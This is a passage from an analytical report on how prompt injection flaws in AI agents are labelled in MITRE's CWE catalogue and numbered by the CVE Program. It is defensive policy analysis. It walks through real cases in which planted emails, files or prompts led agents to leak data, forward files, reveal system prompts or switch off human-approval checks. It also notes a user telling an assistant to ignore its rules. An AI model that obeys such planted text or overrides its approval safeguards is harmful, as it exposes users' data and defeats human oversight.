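Whether CaMeL counts as a patch depends on how one defines the flaw. People who write public vulnerability records define it by choosing a weakness type from the CWE catalogue. Since November 2024 the catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The records for EchoLeak and for the flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI all use other entries, partly because of how MITRE wrote CWE-1427.

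### From a suggestion to an entry

Members of the public proposed the entry, according to the history in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. One contributor sent MITRE material on prompt injection in March 2023 and another in August. MITRE used portions of both, along with a fuller submission that Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian sent in June 2024. Its AI working group commented in September, and MITRE published the entry in version 4.16 of the catalogue on 19 November 2024.

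MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as a fault in how a product builds prompts from outside data, which causes the model to confuse the user's input with the developer's directives. MITRE adds that there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from legitimate ones. This fits poorly with the definition, since it implies that there may be no correct way to build the prompt.

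The suggested remedies have the same problem. MITRE rates cleaning the user's input as highly effective. Its example is a program that explains the difference between two catalogue entries. The user is supposed to type two entry numbers, but an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem. The fix is to reject anything that isn't an entry number. This works because entry numbers, unlike emails and calendar invitations, have a fixed form.

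Another example is a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE first suggests adding instructions never to reveal the token, which it claims "significantly" mitigates the risk. The experiments on rewritten skills give reason to doubt this, since some models missed or ignored warnings of this kind. MITRE's further suggestion, to keep secrets out of the prompt, is much stronger.

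MITRE also recommends training, repeated testing and separate software that monitors the model's output. It does not recommend limiting the model's tools or permissions, although David C and Microsoft both make that central to their advice.

### Why command injection is the parent

In the catalogue's hierarchy, CWE-1427 sits under CWE-77, command injection. CWE-77 covers products that build a command from outside input without neutralising "special elements" that could change the command. MITRE explains the connection in the example of the two entry numbers, where the prompt "effectively acts as a command to the chatbot component". On this view, a harness that pastes an email into a prompt makes the same mistake as the web shop that pasted a search term into a query.

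Some flaws match this description closely. According to its record in CIRCL's copy, the task manager Vikunja had an add-on for coding agents that put project titles and task descriptions inside the text the agent treated as its authoritative instructions, so any project member who could edit a title could instruct a colleague's agent. Programmers can correct this kind of misplacement, and version 2.7.1 fixed it. Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, had a similar fault with file and directory names.

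The comparison is weaker when the harness has placed all the content correctly. The text in the calendar invitation contained no special elements, and Gemini followed it anyway. Vikunja's fix has the same limit, because an agent may still follow instructions in a task description after the add-on has moved the description out of the instruction block.

MITRE acknowledges this objection but gives it less weight than David C does. In *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the catalogue's AI-related entries, MITRE writes that the distinction between control and data "is not necessarily as deep as currently considered" by AI researchers. It reasons that the catalogue describes insecure behaviour, whatever its cause. That is a fair defence of the entry's placement, because a catalogue has to group related weaknesses. But developers also use the catalogue to find remedies, and the parent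 entry leads them to expect that neutralising the input will solve the problem.

Microsoft's first label for EchoLeak was therefore the parent of the specific entry for prompt injection, and its second, CWE-74, is one level above that.

### The entry for unchecked output

MITRE added CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", one version earlier, in 4.15, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*. It covers products that call a generative model and do not adequately check its output against their security, content or privacy policy.

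In the case of the assistant that forwarded the invoices, CWE-1427 covers the prompt, in which the harness placed a stranger's email beside the user's request. CWE-1426 covers the step after the model answered, when the harness acted on the model's output and sent the invoices. The advice under CWE-1426 is therefore closer to David C's. A copy of the entry at CVE Find includes MITRE's recommendation to run the model in an untrusted or non-privileged space, because nobody can trust its output. MITRE also warns there that in a system of agents, one model's output could trigger other agents unpredictably.

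MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* marks CWE-1426 as "discouraged" for labelling real vulnerabilities. According to GCVE's copy of the entry, this is because MITRE may still revise it as research continues. Few people use the entry, and GCVE's copy lists only three records, one of them for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

GCVE also files CVE-2025-31363 under this entry. Mattermost, a team chat program, had an AI plugin that did not restrict which domains the model could contact. A logged-in user could exploit this through prompt injection to take data from a server that the victim could reach. The missing restriction is the part Mattermost could fix, and the entry's name comes close to describing it. MITRE advises against using this entry, though it best describes a harness carrying out a manipulated model's instructions.

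### No clear home for indirect injection

Each entry has a mapping note with MITRE's advice on choosing a label. For CWE-1427, MITRE asks people to make sure that the problem is improper neutralisation while the product builds the prompt. It says a different entry might be needed for jailbreaking, or if the main concern is a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". MITRE does not name the entries to use instead.

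The reasoning is sound for some products. If a harness loads instructions from a stranger's file that it had no reason to load, the mistake is trusting the file, and better neutralisation would not address it. But the best-known attacks on agents come through material the agent has to read. The email assistant was right to open mail from strangers, because the user had asked for a summary of it. Several existing entries could apply to that case, but each has a drawback.

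| Entry | What it covers | Fit with the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | Prompts that lead the model to confuse input with directives | Describes the mechanism, but the mapping note points elsewhere |
| CWE-1426 | Unchecked model output | Describes the harness's mistake, but MITRE discourages its use |
| CWE-349 | Accepting untrusted data along with trusted data | Describes the mixing, but the assistant has to read both |
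| CWE-829 | Including functionality from an untrusted source | Suits files that change an agent's set-up, not ordinary mail |
| CWE-250 | Running with more privilege than necessary | Applies only if the assistant never needed to send mail |
| CWE-862 | Missing authorisation check | Applies if the harness should have checked whether the request justified the action |

The last entry is probably the most useful to the company that built the assistant, since it identifies something to add. But it would not show that a planted message was involved, so a researcher studying prompt injection would not find the case.

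Many record writers ignore the note. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE identifiers, put "indirect prompt injection" in the titles of two October records, for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, and filed both under CWE-1427. INCIBE also used CWE-1427 for something close to a jailbreak. Its record for the Millie chatbot, which CIRCL reproduces, describes a user evading restrictions that came from the model's training and getting answers the chatbot should have refused.

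MITRE's wording encourages readers to equate prompt injection with CWE-1427. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name for the weakness, so anyone who searches the catalogue for the term will find that entry. But it explains the name more carefully, as an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether through this weakness or others.

### Four records under one label

The vulnerabilities recorded under CWE-1427 vary considerably in cause, as four of the records show. If CWE-1427 describes a type of mistake, they should share a cause.

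In February 2025 GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track work, disclosed CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 until GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The attacker needed an account and some action by another user, which suggests that the attack relied on planted text. The prompt injection label identifies the method of attack but not the cause, and GitLab did not explain in the record which control had failed or what it had changed. Only people with permission can open the two linked reports. GitLab may have rebuilt the prompt, reduced what the assistant could read, or blocked the route by which the data left.

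**OpsTree REMS, CVE-2026-126767.** REMS is monitoring software with a chat assistant. A logged-in user could ask the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, which might help in writing further attacks. This is direct injection, and it matches MITRE's definition almost word for word, since the model put a user's input ahead of the developer's directives. The more useful lesson, as with the joke-telling agent, is that if a product is safe only while its system prompt stays secret, the developer has put something in the prompt that belongs elsewhere. The record lists no fixed version.

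**DeepSeek-Reasonix, CVE-2026-123653.** The fault was in the part of this open-source agent that searches for documents to load into its memory. The title of a linked report indicates that an attacker could get commands executed through an AGENTS.md file, where projects keep standing instructions for coding agents. OpenAI's Codex had a comparable problem when one run loaded a file that an earlier run had written. The mistake was to accept the file from someone who should not have been giving instructions. The prompt itself was not badly assembled, because the harness was supposed to treat such a file as instructions. VulDB, which wrote the record, added CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data), which fits better than the prompt injection entry. Version 2.53.0 contains a patch.

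CVE-2026-78379 affects Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for people building agents. One of the tools runs Python code after asking a person for consent. It also had a setting that skipped the consent step, and a crafted prompt could lead the model to pass that setting through another tool, so that the code ran without approval. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5 in August 2026.

The Strands flaw is furthest from MITRE's definition. An attacker had to fool the model to benefit, but the mistake was giving the model control of the setting that determined whether it needed permission. If the model had chosen that setting by accident, with no attacker involved, it would also have bypassed human approval. A programmer can prevent this by taking the setting out of the model's control, and can test the fix without a model.

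The same mistake appears elsewhere on the list. In October, Amazon disclosed that a crafted prompt could make another Strands tool stop masking secrets such as cloud credentials. MoviePilot, a program for managing films, had a check on dangerous commands that the model could override by marking the command as confirmed, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. In all of these cases, the developer built a safeguard that the model could turn off or override. Naming this pattern in the catalogue would be valuable because other developers could check for it in an afternoon, but CWE-1427 does not distinguish it from a leaked system prompt.

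The four records therefore share a method of attack but not a root cause. The OpsTree flaw is closest to the weakness MITRE defined. Reasonix trusted the wrong file, Strands let the model control an approval step, and GitLab has not published enough detail to identify the root cause of its flaw.

### What the count of 29 measures

CIRCL's copy of 17 November 2026 lists 29 records under CWE-1427, up from 19 in GCVE's copy of 15 October. The increase could come from more frequent attacks or from a change in labelling habits. VulnCheck wrote four of the ten records with the highest CVE numbers.

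The number undercounts prompt injection flaws. Older cases often lack the label. GCVE's copy of the entry includes four real flaws that MITRE chose as examples, with identifiers from 2023 and 2024, but none of them was among the labelled records in CIRCL's June 2026 copy. Newer cases are missing because vendors prefer other entries, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. Microsoft knows the entry, since it used CWE-1427 in August for a flaw in its Edge browser for iPhones. The Mattermost flaw is missing because it is labelled CWE-1426. Others, such as the first Claude Code finding and the Codex one, never received an identifier.

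Similar flaws can also get different labels when the same organisation publishes them. GitHub was the numbering authority for both the Claude Code flaw that involved Hugging Face and a flaw in nnU-Net, an image analysis framework whose maintainers ran Anthropic's agent on every new issue. Only the nnU-Net flaw, which let any GitHub user write text that went straight into the agent's prompt, is labelled CWE-1427. The two flaws are not identical, but both required a stranger's text to mislead the agent.

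A few records probably shouldn't be on the list. Johnson Controls, which makes building control systems, used CWE-1427 for an installer that allows "search order hijacking", in which a program loads an attacker's file because it searches the wrong location first. Apart from the name of the weakness, nothing in the description concerns a language model, so it looks like someone selected the wrong entry from a menu. MCP Calculate Server, a calculator for AI agents, executed mathematical expressions as code without checking them. Its record also has the code injection label, which would have been enough.

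These errors also affect MITRE's annual Top 25, which uses the labels in CVE records to rank weaknesses by how common and how severe they are. In *News & Events* (2026), MITRE acknowledges that label quality affects the list's accuracy and mentions overly broad choices as a common problem. Developers who set priorities from that ranking would underestimate prompt injection as long as EchoLeak and similar vulnerabilities are counted as general injection.

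### What versions 4.20 and 5.0 make possible

Version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, added the guide to AI-related entries, which the catalogue calls a view, but no new weaknesses. The view has 17 weaknesses. Four are specific to AI, including CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, and 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, such as missing authorisation and server-side request forgery. MITRE also lists three of the four AI entries among the ordinary ones.

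The view cannot be used as a label, but it makes a fuller description of EchoLeak easier to find. The model followed an outsider's text (CWE-1427), and a Teams service then fetched an address for the attacker (server-side request forgery, CWE-918). MITRE describes one of its examples as a chain of these two entries. Microsoft could have listed both, which would have given operators of similar assistants something to check.

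In the view, MITRE also lists "excessive agency", OWASP's term for agents that can do more than they should, as another name for CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges. MITRE says in a note to the view that it is "still difficult to distinguish" common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, and that research into the weaknesses is at an early stage.

Version 5.0 followed on 28 October. It changed the structure of the catalogue, and three of the changes could help with prompt injection:

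- **Dimensions** state which aspects of a weakness an entry is about, such as a behaviour, a resource or a technology. MITRE can also attach them to the link between two entries to show how they differ. It could keep CWE-1427 under command injection and state there that a prompt, unlike a command, has no dependable way of neutralising input.
- **Overlaps** links entries that partly cover the same ground. MITRE could connect CWE-1427 with CWE-349 or CWE-1426, so that someone who arrives with an indirect injection sees the alternatives that the mapping note leaves out.
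- **AI lifecycle phases** record where in the making of an AI system a weakness arises or a test applies. This could help a security team decide whether a report belongs with the model's developer or with the company that built the harness.

MITRE has so far applied only the phases to CWE-1427. CIRCL's copy of the new version lists one way of introducing the weakness, failing to prepare the model for malicious input, under the phase "AI: Training" and the tests for the weakness under "AI: Prompting". The entry's only listed relationship is still to CWE-77. Many security tools may miss the new information for some time. MITRE publishes a parallel version, 4.21, for software that reads the old format, and it includes some of the additions only as notes or in reduced form.

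Version 5.0 also adds 16 weaknesses, but they are not evidence that the catalogue now covers agents better. MITRE's announcement discusses only one of them at length, CWE-1461, which concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation and in the finished circuit. The announcement's AI content is about how entries are structured. In the two weeks after the release, the OpsTree, Reasonix and Vikunja records were still assigned CWE-1427.

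### Lists that sort attacks

Other lists classify what attackers do or what can go wrong, rather than root causes. OWASP's 2026 list for language models defines prompt injection so broadly that all four records would fit under that one heading, so it distinguishes them no better than CWE-1427 does.

OWASP's separate list for agents has finer categories. It opens with "agent goal hijack", where an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do, and has other headings for tool misuse, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory. GitLab's flaw would probably go under goal hijack, and the Strands flaw under tool misuse or code execution. But the headings overlap, since an attacker may hijack an agent's goal in order to misuse a tool. They are useful to a team reviewing its own design, but less suited to sorting records, because two careful people should give the same record the same label.

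MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It treats prompt injection as a technique with direct and indirect forms, and jailbreaking as a separate technique. ATLAS has an obvious place for both cases that the note to CWE-1427 sends elsewhere, because it only has to describe the attacker's method. That description is useful to an investigator reporting how an intruder got in, but a developer needs to know what to change.

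The two kinds of list barely refer to each other, which makes them less useful. CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 shows no link to CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns. According to MITRE, D3FEND, which catalogues defences, also has no related attack or defence for the entry, though the page is experimental. Some records use older attack patterns instead. Amazon's record for the consent flaw, for example, gives the attack pattern as command injection.

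### Extend, split or name the missing control

MITRE could extend CWE-1427 by rewriting the mapping note so that indirect injection belongs there. This would take little work, match what VulnCheck and others already do, and give researchers a better count. But the entry would become another name for an attack, and a developer would learn no more from the label than from the record's title.

Splitting the entry is the more natural step because the catalogue is built as a tree. CWE-1427 is at the "base" level, and MITRE could add narrower "variants" below it. One could cover outside text that the harness puts among its instructions, as in Vikunja, and another could cover instruction files from untrusted sources, as in Reasonix. A split between direct and indirect injection would be less helpful because it sorts cases by who the attacker is, while the model's part in the failure is the same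 in both. Finer entries would also help only if people chose them, and MITRE's complaint about broad labels suggests that many would not.

The remaining option is to classify each flaw by the control that was missing or failed. Thacker and Meged both argue for something like this, and several records already describe flaws this way. VulnCheck's account of LangAlpha, for instance, attributes the danger to tools with no list of permitted commands and no human approval. Developers can act on such a description and test the result. But people may disagree about which controls a product should have had. Whether Gemini's calendar feature was "missing" a confirmation step, for example, is a judgement about the product. A vendor could also use this method to keep prompt injection out of its records entirely.

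The best way to use the current catalogue is to name the failed control first and add CWE-1427 whenever an attacker had to mislead a model. CVE records already allow several labels. The record for Lavish, an editor that works with AI agents, lists missing authentication and two other faults alongside CWE-1427, so readers can see both what to repair and how an attacker could reach the agent. MITRE also accepts that CWE-1427 can occur on its own or result from another weakness.

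Classification would work better if CVE records showed which weakness led to another. They now only list the types, so a reader has to work out the chain from the description. The catalogue also needs an entry that people are allowed to use for a harness that carries out a model's request without checking it. CWE-1426 comes close, but it covers every kind of unchecked output, from offensive text to executable code, and MITRE still advises against using it. A narrower entry for tool calls would cover the email assistant and the Strands consent flaw, and probably the calendar invitation too.

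## The CVE Program's rules on which flaws get an identifier

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to decide that a flaw deserves a record before anyone can choose a weakness type for it. Those decisions varied for the attacks on coding agents, and only some of the findings received an identifier. The CVE Program tells CNAs how to decide in its operational rules, whose current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Most of the rules on whether a flaw qualifies are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("must").

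The rules are hardest to apply when one attack works on many products. Suppose three companies use a fourth company's model to build a mail assistant, a help-desk assistant and a news summariser respectively. A researcher finds a planted instruction that all three products follow. The mail assistant forwards private files to a stranger, the help-desk assistant shows one customer's record to another, and the news summariser writes its summary in rhyme.

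### What counts as a vulnerability

The programme's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable instances of a weakness and also conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A flaw can therefore qualify without anyone finding a faulty line of code. The mail assistant's users never wrote down that strangers may not have their files, but the policy is obvious, so the mail and help-desk cases qualify. The rhyming summary does not, because a CNA should not count behaviour that has no security impact.

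The August revision clarified that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Classifiers that look for planted instructions are imperfect in this sense, so a new wording that fooled Microsoft's classifier would not get an identifier by itself. The gap in Copilot's link filter would get one, because it was a specific flaw in the filter.

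A model's training to ignore outside instructions is harder to classify. Its developer could call the training an imperfect defence, in which case getting past it with a particular sentence would not count as a flaw in the model. A researcher could answer that the training is fundamentally ineffective if persistent attackers usually get through. The programme makes an exception for fundamentally ineffective defences but does not specify how often a defence has to fail to qualify.

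CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly if the settings are surprising or let an attacker in directly. Gemini CLI automatically trusted any folder it found in a pipeline, which fits that description. A CNA may decide otherwise when a default is widely known and consistently documented, which gives vendors an argument for refusing an identifier. OpenAI used a similar argument to defend the Codex sandbox.

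### Three products, one model

A CNA counts flaws separately if they are "independently fixable", meaning a vendor could repair one and leave the other. The mail company could require approval before its assistant forwards files, and the help-desk company could restrict which records its assistant reads. Neither change would protect the other company's customers, so under this test the flaws are two vulnerabilities and get two identifiers.

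Both companies use the same model. The closest rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, and the number of identifiers depends on whether that functionality can be used securely. If the companies had instead shared a faulty harness, they would share one identifier, because products that share vulnerable code must not get separate ones.

| Is there a secure way to use the model? | What the CNA does |
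|---|---|
| Yes | Must give each known vulnerable product its own identifier |
| No | Must assign a single identifier |
| The CNA is uncertain | Should give each known vulnerable product its own identifier |

If a "secure way" means a model that never follows planted text, no developer can offer one, and a single identifier would cover both products and presumably name the model. If it means a product in which planted text cannot get files forwarded, a secure way more plausibly exists, since CaMeL or a harness that cannot forward files would provide it. That would point to a separate identifier for each product. The number of records therefore also depends on the earlier question of how to define the flaw.

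Two of the three rows lead to one identifier per product, so the rules favour identifiers for applications. That suits the two companies, because each can fix its own product. But other users of the model may have the same problem and would find only records about somebody else's software. A popular model could also lead to hundreds of records that differ in little except the product's name.

A CNA that is unsure whether two faults can be fixed independently should assign only one identifier. It should also count two causes as one vulnerability if one depends on the other, as when one memory error occurs only because of another. Microsoft's single record for EchoLeak is defensible on that basis, since the leak needed the whole chain. But Microsoft could have closed the Teams relay without changing Copilot, which is a reason to give the relay its own identifier.

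### Who decides, and how disputes run

If a vendor that is a CNA declines its first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

If a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must judge for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, direct another CNA to assign it an identifier within a further 72 hours.

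A researcher who hasn't published a flaw is in a weaker position. If the vendor accepts that the flaw exists but won't assign an identifier, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort for one, or assign it directly if their own organisation is a CNA with the right scope. If the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure. Publication lets a Root overrule the vendor, so researchers have a reason to publish early, even though coordinated disclosure asks them to wait.

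In the example, the mail company might say the fault lies in the model and refer the report to the model's developer, as it would for any faulty component. The developer might reply that the model works as designed and that the mail company gave it too much access. Each company would then have a reasonable ground for refusing to assign an identifier, and the researcher would not get one.

Two rules help in that situation. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for a vendor's denial. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier anyway, so people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under one name. If consensus develops around such an issue, the programme must consider changing its rules.

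Anyone may dispute a decision or the content of a record, but the parties should first try to settle the matter themselves before starting the formal procedure. A published record can carry a "disputed" tag, which must come with an explanation. In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed what to do about records that stay disputed permanently. One suggestion was that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others thought it more useful to show both views and let readers judge by their own circumstances. Showing both views suits prompt injection fairly well, because a company that connects an agent to its payroll may need to know about behaviour that the vendor considers normal.

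The arbiters also depend on vendors for information. Daniel Larson of CISA said at a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026) that CNAs of last resort may have to decide from incomplete technical details and rely on suppliers for product expertise. They depend on vendors more when the product is a hosted assistant, because outsiders can see its answers but not its harness.

### Services that only the vendor runs

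CNAs must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rules name cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. A vendor therefore cannot refuse an identifier just because its assistant runs online or contains a model.

The vendor can still avoid a record by not disclosing the flaw. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or soon will be. It should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires others to act or assess their risk, but it does not have to. If the help-desk company found the planted sentence itself and fixed its service, its customers might never learn that their records had been exposed.

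A CVE record must carry the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag if every known affected product in it exists only as a fully hosted service. Microsoft used this tag for EchoLeak. A single record could not have the tag if it covered both a mail assistant that runs on its maker's servers and a help-desk program that customers install themselves. The mail assistant's customers might then look for an update that does not exist. Separate records would avoid this.

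CNAs may also identify affected products by date. This would help customers of hosted assistants, who never see a version number but could check their logs for the period before a fix.

### An unpublished playbook and an unrelated pilot

The programme has had an AI Working Group since August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the programme's position, and the CVE Board agreed on a blog post to explain the findings, partly so that formal guidance would not surprise anyone. In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook aims to clarify when prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files should get an identifier.

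The minutes of that meeting include no figures or examples to support the group's view that most issues arise in the applications of models. Members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and several supported adding worked case studies to the CVE website.

The programme does not appear to have published the playbook since. The August 2026 rules do not list it among their companion documents, and they mention artificial intelligence only as a technology whose involvement cannot by itself decide whether a flaw gets an identifier. A CNA assessing the three products would have to reason from general rules, and two careful CNAs could assign different numbers of identifiers.

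The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers AI laboratories a role as CNAs for vulnerabilities that their models discover, because those models may find flaws faster than the existing process can absorb. One sentence in the document could be read as covering flaws in the laboratories' own products, but the operating requirements are written for software that belongs to someone else. A laboratory may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the supplier first, and may assign an identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

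The pilot runs for six months before a formal review. Under it, a laboratory could assign an identifier to a prompt injection flaw that its model found in a small company's agent. The laboratory would need a human check and reproducible evidence, which is harder to provide for an attack that works only some of the time. The pilot does not make a laboratory responsible for assigning identifiers to prompt injections against its own model, or change who decides those cases.

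### NVIDIA's case for numbering only applications

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, goes further than the working group. In NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, its AI security team argues that a model is a mathematical object that other software loads and uses, and that vulnerabilities are in the other software. The team proposes two questions for anyone who wants to number a flaw in a model:

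1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it?

NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. It argues that a model following a hostile prompt is applying its parameters as trained, and that the application has failed to detect or limit the prompt. Similar attacks work on all models, so a record for one of them would only repeat common knowledge. NVIDIA makes the same argument about attackers who copy a model through repeated queries or extract its training data. It allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned in training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that people can track and avoid.

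NVIDIA compares the model to a database. In a SQL injection, the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing on unsafe queries. David C's objection applies here too, since a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. A developer who neglects an available protection is at fault in a way that a developer without one is not. The programme's own counting rule reflects this difference, since it gives a single identifier to a component that nobody can use securely.

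The programme has also assigned identifiers to problems inherent in a technology. Under its rules, changes over time may create new vulnerabilities, and the example given is cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers grew faster. Although no patch can fix such an algorithm, an identifier is useful because it supports advice to stop using the algorithm. NVIDIA could reply that engineers had stronger algorithms to move to, whereas a company that switches models will still be exposed to prompt injection.

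That reply is less convincing when models differ as much as they do on Gray Swan's tracker, where NVIDIA's own Nemotron model failed far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Someone choosing a model needs to know about this difference, but a benchmark shows it better than a CVE record, which has no natural place for a failure rate.

A string of characters that disables one release of a model but has no effect on the next would be a stronger case for a record. It would satisfy the second question because it is specific to that model and users could fix the problem by updating. Whether it satisfies the first depends on what the developer promised. If a developer tells customers that its model ranks their instructions above text from a web page, that promise looks like an explicit security policy, and the string would violate it. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition mentions guarantees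 of confidentiality, integrity and availability but leaves out the part about policies.

NVIDIA's advice is mostly right for everyday use. The mail company can add an approval step this week and list the version that contains it, while the model's developer can offer only a lower failure rate in the next release. The advice works less well as a fixed rule because it would also exclude the occasional fault that only the model's developer can fix.

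### Uneven practice

CNAs have counted similar attacks in quite different ways. Six of the cases with the clearest public accounts show the range.

| Case | What the researchers described | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | Three vulnerabilities in one chain | 1 |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | Three stages in one chain | 1 |
| ReLeak (Microsoft) | Three separate routes for data to leave | 3 |
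| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Three findings, reported in turn | 1 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Two failures in one advisory | 1, for one of the failures |
| Codex (OpenAI) | One finding | 0 |

According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, SearchLeak's single identifier also covers the relay through Bing, although Bing is a separate Microsoft service.

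ReLeak is the most instructive of the six. The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed it on 3 December 2026. A planted email could again make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect private data. The data could leave through an image that Bing fetched, links in documents that Copilot generated, or the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes all three to one underlying vulnerability, Copilot's failure to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions.

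Microsoft patched the three routes on different dates between 17 September and 15 November, so they were independently fixable, and giving each its own identifier follows the rules. The shared cause has no identifier, so anyone tracking the three will see three problems closed and may not realise that a fourth route would reopen the same underlying problem.

Two of the three records were still marked "reserved" when Infosecurity Magazine reported the attacks, so their details were not yet public. A CNA should publish within 72 hours of learning that someone else has made an identifier public, so Microsoft was not necessarily late. In the meantime, customers had to rely on the researchers' account.

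Microsoft also assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The public record, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on 22 January. Its description mentions only the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised attacker over a network, and its weakness type is command injection. Neither shows that the attack worked through planted text. Almost three months later, in April, Capsule Security, a start-up, described the attack as an indirect prompt injection and named it ShareLeak. The record lists a dash as the affected version and no fixed version, although Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that Microsoft had patched the flaw.

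Lists of incidents do not give a reliable overall rate of CVE coverage. OWASP (2026) published a round-up of exploits for 1 January to 11 April that it says is not designed to be exhaustive, and its second-quarter edition has six selected cases. The first-quarter list also includes events that no identifier for an AI product would cover. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* highlights a breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help scout their targets and write exploits. Because the attackers used the models as tools, the absence of a CVE for either would not be a gap in the programme. Dividing the number of identifiers on such a list by the number of incidents would make coverage look worse than it is.

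Researchers who start from the CVE list must find the AI flaws among all the others. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on AI itself. A count made this way leaves out flaws that never received a CVE identifier.

### What an identifier is worth without a fix

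Zafran says that when AI flaws have no shared names and each researcher describes an attack differently, security teams find it harder to write detection rules, plan mitigations and set deadlines for repairs. Zafran sells security products, but this point does not depend on its commercial interest.

Two attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, show how hard it can be to tell flaws apart without a shared identifier. Capsule Security's PipeLeak, disclosed in April 2026, used text planted in the public forms that companies use to collect sales enquiries. In September another firm, Zenity, disclosed SalesBleed, which began with the same kind of form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that Zenity told Salesforce in June and that on 18 August Salesforce closed a gap in its control on outgoing links. Neither this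 article nor Help Net Security's gives an identifier for SalesBleed. One may still exist, but a customer who reads both articles cannot tell whether SalesBleed was a new flaw, a way around an earlier repair or the same flaw under a second name.

An identifier would be less useful for a flaw with no fixed version, such as the shared cause of the three ReLeak attacks. The rules already provide for a similar case. Records for flaws in products that vendors no longer support carry the tag "unsupported-when-assigned". Administrators who see that tag know not to expect an update and that they have to replace or isolate the product. A record for an unfixed agent flaw could likewise prompt a company to withdraw a tool from its assistant. It would also give people one place to check for a fix, since a CNA should update the record when one becomes available.

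A CVE record for a flaw that affects every version would make scanners raise an alert that no administrator could clear. If every product that contains a language model carried such an alert, administrators would soon ignore it. Participants at the July forum already reported sharply higher workloads and difficulty separating useful findings from noise. Ray Carney of Tenable, which makes scanners, said there that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

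The record would be more useful if it described the conditions under which the flaw can be exploited. The CVE Program recommends, in its terms for the laboratory pilot, documenting configurations, exposure and other conditions for an attack, and offering controls to customers who cannot update. For the mail assistant, the record could state that the attack requires the assistant to read outside mail and forward files without approval. A customer who has turned off forwarding could then close the alert, even though the model would still follow the planted sentence.

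## Severity scores: CVSS and OWASP's scoring system for agents

Customers who have turned off forwarding can close an alert about the mail assistant, but those who still need it have to decide how urgent the flaw is compared with everything else waiting. Most administrators start from the CVSS score. EchoLeak has two official scores, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The two scores for the Claude Code flaw that involved Hugging Face came from different versions of CVSS, but both EchoLeak scores use version 3.1, so Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about the attack itself.

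### Eight questions about a flaw

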